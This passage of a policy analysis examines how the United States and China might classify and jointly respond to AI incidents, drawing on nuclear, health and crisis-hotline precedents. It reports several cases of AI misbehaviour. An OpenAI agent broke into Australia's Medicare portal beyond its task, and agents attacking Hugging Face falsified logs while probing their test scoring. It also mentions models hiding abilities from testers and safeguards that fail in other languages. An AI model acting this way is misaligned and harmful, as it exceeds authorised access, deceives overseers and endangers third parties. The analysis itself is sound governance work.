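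The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has the most practical experience. Ten governments launched it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members include Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, and the United States takes part through CAISI. China is not a member and is not publicly known to have asked to join. CnAISDA acts as the Chinese counterpart from outside the network. In July another Chinese institution, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models.

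In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes linking the institutes to the UN panel so that a wider range of countries helps decide what to measure and how. This would also give Chinese experts an indirect voice in the institutes' work without requiring the US to admit China as a member. The Trump administration voted against the panel, so it might still reject the link.

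### Standards, trade and procurement

Technical standards can spread without governments agreeing on the risk levels. The main committee for AI standards is SC 42, a joint committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat and China is a full participant, so it is one of the few places where experts from both countries already draft AI texts together. National standards bodies send the experts, many of whom work for companies.

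SC 42 has published a vocabulary, guidance on managing AI risk and a standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for how organisations should run their AI systems. A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate shows that the company has procedures for handling risk, but it doesn't grade how dangerous a particular model is. The committee could write test procedures for the network-breaking model much more easily than it could agree on a rating for it.

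Neither the US nor China could block an ISO standard alone in the final vote. Each participating country has one vote, and a draft passes if two-thirds of those voting approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that also writes AI standards, the head of the standards bureau promises that "every step forward is determined by consensus decision" (ITU, 2025), which gives a persistent objector much more power. A text that one power dislikes is therefore more likely to pass at ISO, but neither power is as likely to ignore a text agreed at the ITU.

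A standard gains force when buyers ask for it. Kenya's health ministry could require every supplier of an AI agent to show that an accredited laboratory had run a specified test and that the agent had stayed within its assigned systems during the test. The supplier would pay for the test, and Kenya wouldn't need its own laboratory or a treaty. One small buyer has little leverage over OpenAI or Alibaba, but twenty countries with the same clause in their contracts would have more.

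This wouldn't work well for open-weight models, because a hospital that downloads one has no supplier to ask for a certificate. Trade rules also help less than one might expect. The requirement to base technical rules on international standards covers goods, but online access to a model is arguably a service, for which the corresponding rules are weaker. Governments can also depart from a standard for national security reasons. Xi objected to stretching the concept of national security in AI in his Shanghai speech, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), but China also relies on national security in its own technology rules.

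The table sets out what each body could contribute and where the two powers stand.

| Body | Possible contribution | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Evidence, perhaps a risk taxonomy | Voted against appointing it | Voted for it |
| Global Dialogue | Political discussion among all UN members | Calls it overreach; sent a working-level official | Supports a central UN role |
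| Network of safety institutes | Shared test methods | Member, through CAISI | Not a member |
| ISO/IEC committee | Terms and test procedures | Participates and runs the secretariat | Participates |
| WAICO | Training, possibly standards | Not a founder | Founder and host |
| G20 | Endorsement by large economies | Host; proposed the Carolina Principles | Endorsed the principles |

None of the six bodies in the table has a mandate to set risk levels and good relations with both the United States and China. The ISO/IEC committee comes closest to having good relations with both, and it is the least political of the six. However, an international standard typically takes about three years to develop, and several generations of models would be released and replaced in that time.

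### The nuclear event scale

Governments have solved parts of this problem before. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the nuclear agency of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, developed the nuclear event scale together, and more than 70 countries now use it. The lowest three of its seven levels are called "incidents" and the top four "accidents". Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it.

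Officials judge an event by three criteria:

- harm to people and the environment
- loss of control or damage to radiation barriers inside the plant
- failure of the safety measures meant to prevent an accident, even if no radiation escaped

The highest result determines an event's level. Each country rates its own events, and the IAEA only passes the ratings on. The IAEA also advises against using the scale to compare countries' safety records, a rule that would be useful for the United States and China.

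The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan tested this system. A tsunami disabled the plant's cooling on 11 March 2011, and the next day the Japanese regulator gave the accident a provisional rating of four. On 18 March it raised the rating for three of the reactors to five. On 12 April it rated the whole accident seven, the highest level and the same as Chernobyl.

Most of the radiation had escaped in March. In April the regulator changed its estimate of how much, though the plant had not become more dangerous. A level-seven release is equivalent to more than several tens of thousands of terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131. One Japanese agency now estimated 370,000 and another 630,000. Both estimates were so far above the threshold that the grade was the same.

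National self-rating was therefore a month late in the worst case. Foreign governments with their own measurements could also challenge the rating, and didn't have to wait for Japan to revise it. The French regulator said within days that the accident should be rated at least a six, and American aircraft were mapping the fallout within a week. By 16 March the American government was advising its citizens to stay 50 miles from the plant, while Japan had ordered people to leave the area within about 12 miles.

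The Fukushima accident is fairly favourable evidence for a common scale. Japan's regulator raised the accident's grade on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale when the evidence required it, despite some damage to its own reputation. But that scale is meant for explaining events to the public. A separate treaty, which governments signed after Chernobyl, requires them to warn each other of accidents that might spread radiation across borders. The United States and China could also separate warnings from grading for AI, and agree on when to warn each other before they agree on how to grade incidents.

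### The health regulations

The International Health Regulations deal with the first of those functions. They bind almost every country in the world, and a health ministry applies them by asking four questions about an unusual event:

1. Is its impact on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

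If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of its assessment. It must also report a few diseases, such as smallpox, whatever the answers. The country decides whether to notify, but the WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an international emergency. There was only one grade of emergency until September 2025, when amendments added a higher one for pandemics.

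The four questions exist largely because of China's first SARS outbreak. People in southern China began falling ill in November 2002, but the Chinese government did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003. The regulations then required countries to report only three diseases, so they did not cover a new one. In 2005, governments replaced the list with the questions so that unfamiliar diseases would be covered. A fixed list of reportable AI incidents could likewise miss new kinds of incident.

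China's record since then has been uneven. In 2013 it promptly notified the WHO of human infections with a new bird flu, H7N9, and shared the genetic data. At the end of 2019, the WHO's office in China learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases from a notice on the Wuhan health authority's website. The WHO asked for details on 1 January 2020, and China replied on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the new coronavirus by about that date, but no one published the genome until a Chinese scientist's team released it on 11 January. The duty to report gave the WHO grounds to ask for details but did not prevent the delay.

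The United States rejected the new amendments in July 2025, arguing that they threatened American sovereignty, and left the WHO in January 2026. Its legal position under the older text is now unclear. The current administration would probably object on the same grounds to an AI scheme with a central body to receive reports. A bilateral channel would avoid that objection, which is one reason to start with the United States and China.

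Countries that report honestly can also suffer for it. South African scientists quickly identified the Omicron coronavirus variant in November 2021, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa. The fourth question makes this worse, because a country that expects restrictions has a stronger duty to report but also a stronger reason to keep quiet. Similarly, if a government disclosed a dangerous failure in one of its own AI models, other countries might ban the developer's products. An AI agreement would need some protection for countries that report early, such as a promise to consult them before imposing a ban.

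### What carries over to AI

The four questions would need few changes to cover AI events. If an AI agent from an American laboratory disabled the records of three Chinese hospitals, the harm would be serious and the event unusual. American officials would therefore have to report it within a day, even if they didn't yet know whether a criminal or a malfunction caused it.

The test also covers the case that the two governments' cyber scales would miss, in which a widely used model is found to have been hiding its abilities from testers. The discovery would be unexpected and the model would already be in use in many countries, so the answer to two of the test's questions would be yes. The nuclear scale would also help, since its third criterion grades failed safeguards. An agent that escaped its sandbox and did nothing further could therefore receive a low rating instead of none.

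A model's grade is harder to check than a nuclear accident's, because outsiders can measure a radiation release but mostly cannot measure a model's capability. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl, more than a thousand kilometres away, before the Soviet government had announced the accident. Foreign experts could challenge Japan's rating of Fukushima, but they would have little basis for challenging a developer's rating of an unreleased model.

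Some evidence is available without a developer's cooperation. Anyone can test an open-weight model. The victim of an attack by an AI agent can learn from its own logs what the agent did on its network, but not what else the agent could have done, and not always whose model it was. The WHO can act on reports from unofficial sources and ask a government to confirm them, and an AI body could do the same with information from security companies or laboratory staff. These are reasons to open a scheme for incidents to many countries well before a scheme for closed models.

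A unit of radioactivity also stays the same from year to year, so the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 can be given the same level. The meaning of a score of twelve networks out of twenty changes as the networks' defences improve. A nuclear regulator also knows where every power station is, while a government may not know who is running a downloaded model on its territory. In such cases the country where the harm occurs may have to make the report, although the developer's country understands the model better.

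### Rules written by two

Even a well-designed scheme faces the objection that two powers would be writing rules for everyone. At the Shanghai conference where China presented WAICO, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Russia argued similarly for its November resolution. Its deputy ambassador to the UN, Dmitry Chumakov, said that the countries supporting it wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain states and corporations (Vesti's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026)). Russia has its own reasons to dislike an arrangement between Washington and Beijing, but the complaint is widespread. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026)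 reports a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states, most of them developing countries, had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives.

Sun denies that he wants a "G2" and argues that no framework can work without the United States and China. That is a good reason to include both, but it doesn't show that they should draft the text before anyone else sees it. He could answer the objection more fully by saying when other countries would join the talks and whether they could change the thresholds. International aviation offers a modest safeguard. A country that cannot or will not follow an international flight standard can stay in the system, but it must notify the UN's aviation agency of the difference so that other countries know about it.

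Developing countries may also want different risks on the list. In their 2024 article, Sun and Sun cited International Monetary Fund research and warned that automation could draw investment away from countries such as Cambodia and Tanzania, whose economies depend on cheap labour. A cross-border scheme limited to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control would leave out this risk. That limit is reasonable because falling wages don't require urgent contact between governments. But a Tanzanian minister could fairly object that the United States and China had drawn up the list around their own fears and left out a danger that worried her voters.

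These governments ask most for capacity. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others chose safety, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called for frameworks that guarantee their "fair inclusion" in shaping AI governance. Under South Africa's presidency in 2025, a G20 task force pledged to promote access to computing power, training and representative datasets in Africa, in a text published by the G20 Research Group. Its *Chair's Statement* called for developing countries to participate meaningfully. The Carolina Principles, which the G20 endorsed a year later without South Africa present, are mainly about innovation.

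Countries with little computing power could still help test AI models for safety. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. But testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. The British institute estimates that a full attempt at its simulated attack with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so two hundred attempts would cost about $9,000. A regional laboratory in Africa or Southeast Asia could afford that, and it could then check a Chinese or American grade for any open-weight model. Skilled staff would be harder to find than money for the runs, and the laboratory would still need the developer's permission to test closed models.

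Who pays for the laboratory also matters. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN's plans for spreading AI rely on private investment that may deepen poorer countries' dependence on a few large firms. He adds that deciding what counts as a risk is a political choice even when scientists make it. If a company or a foreign government supplied both the laboratory's computers and its training, the laboratory might hesitate to give that supplier's model a bad grade. Several countries could share the cost and get equipment from more than one source.

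The other practical demand is for tests in local languages. In 2025, a group of mostly African researchers led by Samuel Segun called for an African AI safety institute and for test sets in more than 25 African languages. The safety institutes' joint tests, which included Swahili, found that safeguards vary with the language. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack in English and Mandarin but agrees in Hausa would pass the tests most likely to come out of US–China talks. It would endanger those two countries too, because an attacker anywhere can type the request in Hausa.

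## Whether a shared classification would lead to joint responses

Even a scale that many countries accepted would not by itself make the United States and China act together. They will probably have to decide whether to respond jointly to an incident before they consider responding jointly to a new model, because in September they agreed to set up a channel for incidents but nothing similar for models.

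### What the two governments have agreed

Each government has published one sentence about the channel. In the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries agree to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is the same except for "AI" in place of "SI".

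Neither sentence gives a start date or defines an incident. InfoCom noted in September that it was unclear what information each side would share. Arab48 added that the White House had not named the agencies responsible. There is no published deadline, so a government could wait three months to call and still comply with the agreement.

The American proposal behind the agreement was a little more specific. On 20 September, Bessent suggested to He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Stanciuc also cites a Nikkei report that the American side planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Bessent's examples were agents that get out of control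 and cyberattacks by non-state actors.

"National security event" is a kind of threshold, but each government decides for itself what threatens its security, and the US and China already disagree about political rumours. The phrase does not appear in either published sentence.

### How specialists would fill the gaps

Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger for a call is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He wants domestic reporting rules in place before the two governments agree on a threshold. He also wants technical staff dedicated to the channel, working through existing safety institutions or new regulators.

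No American federal law makes AI developers report such incidents. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. China's cybersecurity reporting rules of November 2025 mostly put the duty on the organisation that suffers an attack, which has as little as an hour to report if it runs critical infrastructure. Both systems leave a gap in cross-border cases. An American developer might know that its agent had entered a foreign network and not tell the federal government. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American company, there might be no Chinese victim to file a report.

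Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as his hospital example. This would produce few calls, and nobody could dismiss them as trivial, but it would leave out near misses, which are often the least harmful way to learn about a fault. Triolo's trigger would include near misses, but if agents often access websites they shouldn't, the duty officers could receive more reports than they can read.

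Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, sorts incidents by cause instead of size. She separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If either kind affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, she thinks the news should quickly reach both leaders. The distinction is useful because the victim of an accident needs an explanation and help with repairs, while after an attack the two governments may need to find the attacker. But the government reporting an incident may not yet know the cause, so Sisson's division would also need a "cause unknown" category.

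Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Like Chan's selective sharing, this habit can begin before the definitions are finished. Officers who were used to talking would know whom to ask for and what an ordinary call sounds like, and they would have made their mistakes when little was at stake. Triolo thinks a channel could stay useful during periods of tension, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Frequent contact makes that harder because each side reveals something in every call.

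### From an event to a joint response

Officials have to get through roughly six steps between an agent's break-in and any joint action.

| Step | What it needs | How rivalry can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Network logs, and a developer that reviews what its agents did | The victim hides a weakness; the developer hides a scandal |
| Attribute | The victim's logs and the developer's records, side by side | Neither will hand over its half |
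| Grade | Observable facts, such as the number of organisations hit | Each side plays down its own accidents and plays up the other's |
| Notify | A named officer, a deadline, and permission to speak before the facts are complete | The officer waits for political approval, or leaders have cut contact |
| Verify | Evidence that the other side can check | The evidence gives away methods or weaknesses |
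| Act | Power over the developer, the network or the culprits | Each side waits for the other, or uses the incident to demand concessions |

A shared classification would help most with grading. It would help somewhat with notification, because an officer could check whether a case is on the list. If each of the six steps worked four times in five, all six would work only about 26% of the time. A common scale that made grading work every time would raise that to 33%. These numbers are invented, and real failures would cluster, since a quarrel bad enough to stop a call would probably also stop the exchange of evidence. But they illustrate how a common scale could be worth having and still leave most of the difficulty in place.

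Officials don't have to follow the order in the table. They can notify the other government before they know who was responsible, which is often when a call is most useful. Requiring a confirmed cause or an agreed grade before a call would make the channel slower than having no rule.

### Telling a malfunction from an attack

Attributing an AI intrusion means finding out which software did it, who was running the software, and what that person wanted. Investigators may be able to identify the software from the victim's logs, but they are less likely to identify the operator, because intruders rent servers in other countries and log in with stolen passwords. To learn what the operator wanted, investigators need the typed instructions, which the developer or the user usually has.

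Investigators have traditionally filled that gap by looking at behaviour. An intruder that hides its tracks, changes its approach when blocked and picks a government target appears to be working for a state. AI agents now do all of this without anyone telling them to. The agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs, and OpenAI's agent in the Australian case below tried a second government site after failing at the first. Xiao Qian's fear that governments will read system failures as hostile intent is well grounded, because behaviour that used to suggest a hostile government can now also result from a malfunction.

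The country where a model was built is also a poor guide to who is responsible for an attack. According to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. He may have meant attacks by outsiders on American targets, but taken literally the statement is wrong, because OpenAI's models carried out both of the year's best-known intrusions. Anyone can also download a Chinese open-weight model. If a gang in a third country used one to attack an American hospital, China would have had no part in the attack, even though the model was Chinese. It is worrying that Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, talks as if building a model were the same as being responsible for an attack.

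To explain the accident properly, a government whose agent really has malfunctioned may have to reveal that an unreleased model exists, what it can do and which safeguards were off. If the government's intelligence services noticed the intrusion by watching the other country's networks, it would have to reveal that too. But if it says little, the other side will probably not believe it.

A bare denial is weak evidence that an incident was an accident. Suppose Chinese investigators find an American AI agent in a government network and put the chance of an accident at 10%. An American official then calls to say it was an accident. An honest government would make that call perhaps 95% of the time, but a guilty one might make it 80% of the time. The call multiplies the odds of an accident by 95/80, or about 1.2, which raises the probability from 10% to 12%. If the call comes with detailed records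 that an honest government could supply in 60% of cases and a guilty one could fake in 5%, the odds rise twelvefold and the probability reaches 57%.

A call that comes before the victim has noticed anything might be even more persuasive, because a government that had planted an agent on purpose would rarely point it out. A quick call is therefore evidence that the agent was not planted, and it reveals less than sharing internal records would.

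A common category for loss of control could also do harm, because an attacker could claim that its agent had acted "outside its operators' intentions". The two governments could make this excuse less useful by agreeing that whoever ran the agent must stop it, preserve its records and help repair the damage, whatever the cause. The victim would then get the help it needed most without first having to prove that the attack was deliberate.

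### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

The best-documented cross-border case so far involved Australia, not China. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, puts the break-in at four or five in the morning on 19 June in Canberra, still 18 June in the United States.

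The agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said that its models had entered Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

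Nobody in Australia noticed the incident. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of what the company called billions of agent runs. OpenAI wrote to the Australian government on 10 September, four weeks later and twelve weeks after the incident. The message went to a public inbox for reporting security problems, and staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw it almost 36 hours later.

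They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told Australia's signals intelligence agency the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard nothing until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the delay and ordered investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

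Australia is a close American ally, has a safety institute and was dealing with a company willing to apologise to it. If the portal had been Chinese and the incident channel had already existed, the channel could not have shortened the first twelve weeks. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for up to eight weeks and told no one in Australia for the other four, and a channel between two governments can only pass on what one of them knows. Triolo is right to put domestic reporting first. Even with a duty to tell Washington within 15 days of 12 August, the news could have reached Beijing as late as 27 August, ten weeks after the breach.

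The channel would have helped with the next step, because a named officer in Beijing would have been a better recipient than a public inbox, although the message would still have had to pass through China's competing agencies. But OpenAI's email described an open security hole in a Chinese government server, and sending that description through Washington would have shown American agencies how to enter the system before its owners learned of the hole. The US government has a formal process for deciding which newly found software flaws to disclose and which to keep for its own use. Since 2021, China has required companies to report software flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and American officials, in turn, are suspicious about who reads those reports.

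The outcome could have been worse if Chinese staff had spotted the agent in June. They would have seen somebody list files and check whether the server accepted new ones, which is what a human intruder does before planting something. They would also have had the US National Security Agency in mind as a suspect, because China's state security ministry had accused it in October 2025 of breaking into the centre that keeps the country's official time.

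Chinese officials might then have used the channel to ask for an explanation. The Americans could have truthfully replied that they knew nothing about it, then learned in August that the agent was American. By then Beijing would have had good reason to think the first answer was a lie. A duty officer asked about an intrusion should therefore promise to question the developers, and should never deny responsibility on their behalf.

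### Hugging Face and the missing explanation

The attack on Hugging Face shows the same delay on a shorter timescale. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company's agents attacked the platform from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI therefore could not have told anyone what had happened until four days after the disclosure.

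METR, which investigated afterwards, reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the software scoring their test worked. Nobody could have guessed this from the victim's logs, because the evidence was in the agents' reasoning and in more than 70,000 messages and files they had exchanged, all held by OpenAI. A Chinese platform in the victim's position would have had to trust an American company, or an American non-profit to which the company had given access.

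The two cases also give different results under the rules the specialists suggest. The table covers both cases as if their targets had been Chinese, along with the earlier example of an American agent that disables the records of three Chinese hospitals.

| Rule for notifying | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Three hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal: national security events | Doubtful | Possibly | Yes |
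| Triolo: unauthorised access by an agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | No | Depends on the losses | Yes |
| Sisson: research accident or deliberate attack | Accident | Accident | Unknown until someone finds the cause |

Any of these rules would work for the hospitals, or could with small changes, so the choice matters mostly for less serious cases. The Medicare break-in did little damage, yet the Australian government considered it serious enough for a task force and a call from the prime minister. A threshold based only on harm would have kept the break-in out of the channel, and the Australian government would still have been furious when it found out.

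### How earlier crisis channels have behaved

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing at a Chinese airbase. The two governments already had a presidential hotline and a three-year-old agreement on military safety at sea, but American diplomats could not get Chinese officials to answer their calls in the first hours after the collision.

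China said that the American aircraft had swerved into the fighter, while the United States blamed the fighter's pilot for flying too close. The American ambassador negotiated a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission, but did not accept blame for the collision. China released the crew after 11 days. The two governments never agreed on who was at fault, which suggests that they can resolve an incident while still disputing its cause.

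When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked the same day for a call with his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused. China said the balloon was a civilian airship that had blown off course, and the United States said it was spying. Both accounts may have been partly true. Some American officials later thought the wind had carried the balloon away from its planned route, and the Pentagon said the balloon had not collected intelligence while crossing the country. A state could likewise launch a cyber agent deliberately and have it reach a target nobody had chosen, and a classification that offered only "accident" or "attack" would not cover that case.

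Politics has also interrupted routine talks. China suspended meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In October 2023, during the suspension, the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the decade before. The two militaries had agreed on rules for such encounters in 2014 and 2015, but sharing a description of safe flying did not prevent risky intercepts or keep the talks going.

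The meetings have taken place twice a year since they resumed. Global Times (2026) reported that at the latest, held in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, officers reviewed how the two sides had followed the rules for encounters and chose topics for 2027. In September the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and a separate working group on that subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Shanghai talks began two days after the Commerce Department's new chip rule, so at present the military channel can continue through a serious dispute over technology.

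The closest precedent for an AI channel is the cyber agreement of September 2015. Presidents Obama and Xi promised that each country would respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity, and that a hotline would handle problems with those requests. The agreement led to several rounds of ministerial talks, but there is no well-known case in which the two governments used the hotline to defuse a serious intrusion.

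This record is short and consists mostly of dramatic failures, because successful calls tend to go unreported, but it gives some idea of what to expect. An AI channel would probably work well for minor accidents in calm periods and badly in the first hours of a frightening accident, when officials wait for their leaders to decide on a position. A crisis over Taiwan could close it altogether. A day's delay would hardly have mattered in the Medicare case, because the agent had long since gone, but it could matter a great deal if an agent were still copying itself from one hospital to the next.

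Trade disputes could also disrupt the AI channel, because the same officials handle both. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the trade truce faces a deadline in January and that China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures over the latest chip curbs.

The governments could reduce the danger by letting technical staff run the line and giving them standing permission to pass on basic facts. They could also promise to keep the line open when other talks stop. The promise would not bind either leader, but closing the line would then be a separate decision that someone had to defend.

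### What the two governments could do together

The simplest joint response is a *warning*, in which one side tells the other what has happened, which systems it affects and whether it is still going on. As with nuclear accidents, this requires a rule about when to call but not a scale, although two or three levels of urgency would help an officer decide whether to alert a minister immediately. Sisson's rule about nuclear command systems defines one such level, based on the target rather than on any grade for the model.

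They could also share *technical signs of an attack*, such as the network addresses an agent uses, the fingerprints of files it leaves behind, or patterns in the requests it sends. A hospital's security staff can add these to their filters within minutes. Security companies already exchange such data in standard formats, so the two governments would not have to invent one. A filter also blocks a malicious address whether officials call the incident "high" or "moderate". The drawback is that a list of signs reveals what the sender can detect. Governments will share signs of a criminal group's attack, or of their own runaway agent, more readily than signs of anything their spies might use.

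*Parallel action against a non-state group* goes further. The developer would close the account of the gang in the earlier example, which rents an American model to rob a Chinese bank. The bank would give its logs to Chinese police, and both governments would ask the third country to make arrests. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, so each would have to act under its own law. They have done this in drug cases. According to Xinhua, their agencies recently worked together on several cases involving new psychoactive substances and the chemicals used to make them, and arrested dozens of suspects in the two countries. The UN uses "new psychoactive substances" for drugs that the international control treaties don't yet list, so at least part of this cooperation took place without a common international schedule.

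Both governments would have to accept that the gang had committed a crime, but they could disagree about how serious it was. The arrangement would fail if one of them were protecting the gang or believed that the other was. It would also be weaker against a group using an open-weight model, because there would be no account to close.

In one sense, a *coordinated halt* means that during an incident, one government asks the other to get a developer to switch off an agent that is still running. That takes a quick request and a person with access to the off switch. The two governments need to agree only that the agent is where it shouldn't be.

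Stopping the training or release of a whole class of models is the response that really depends on a shared classification. The two governments would need a common threshold to define which models the halt covered, and tests they both trusted to show which models had crossed it. They would also face David Sacks's objection that nobody could check compliance. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd). Such a halt would put much of that value at risk.
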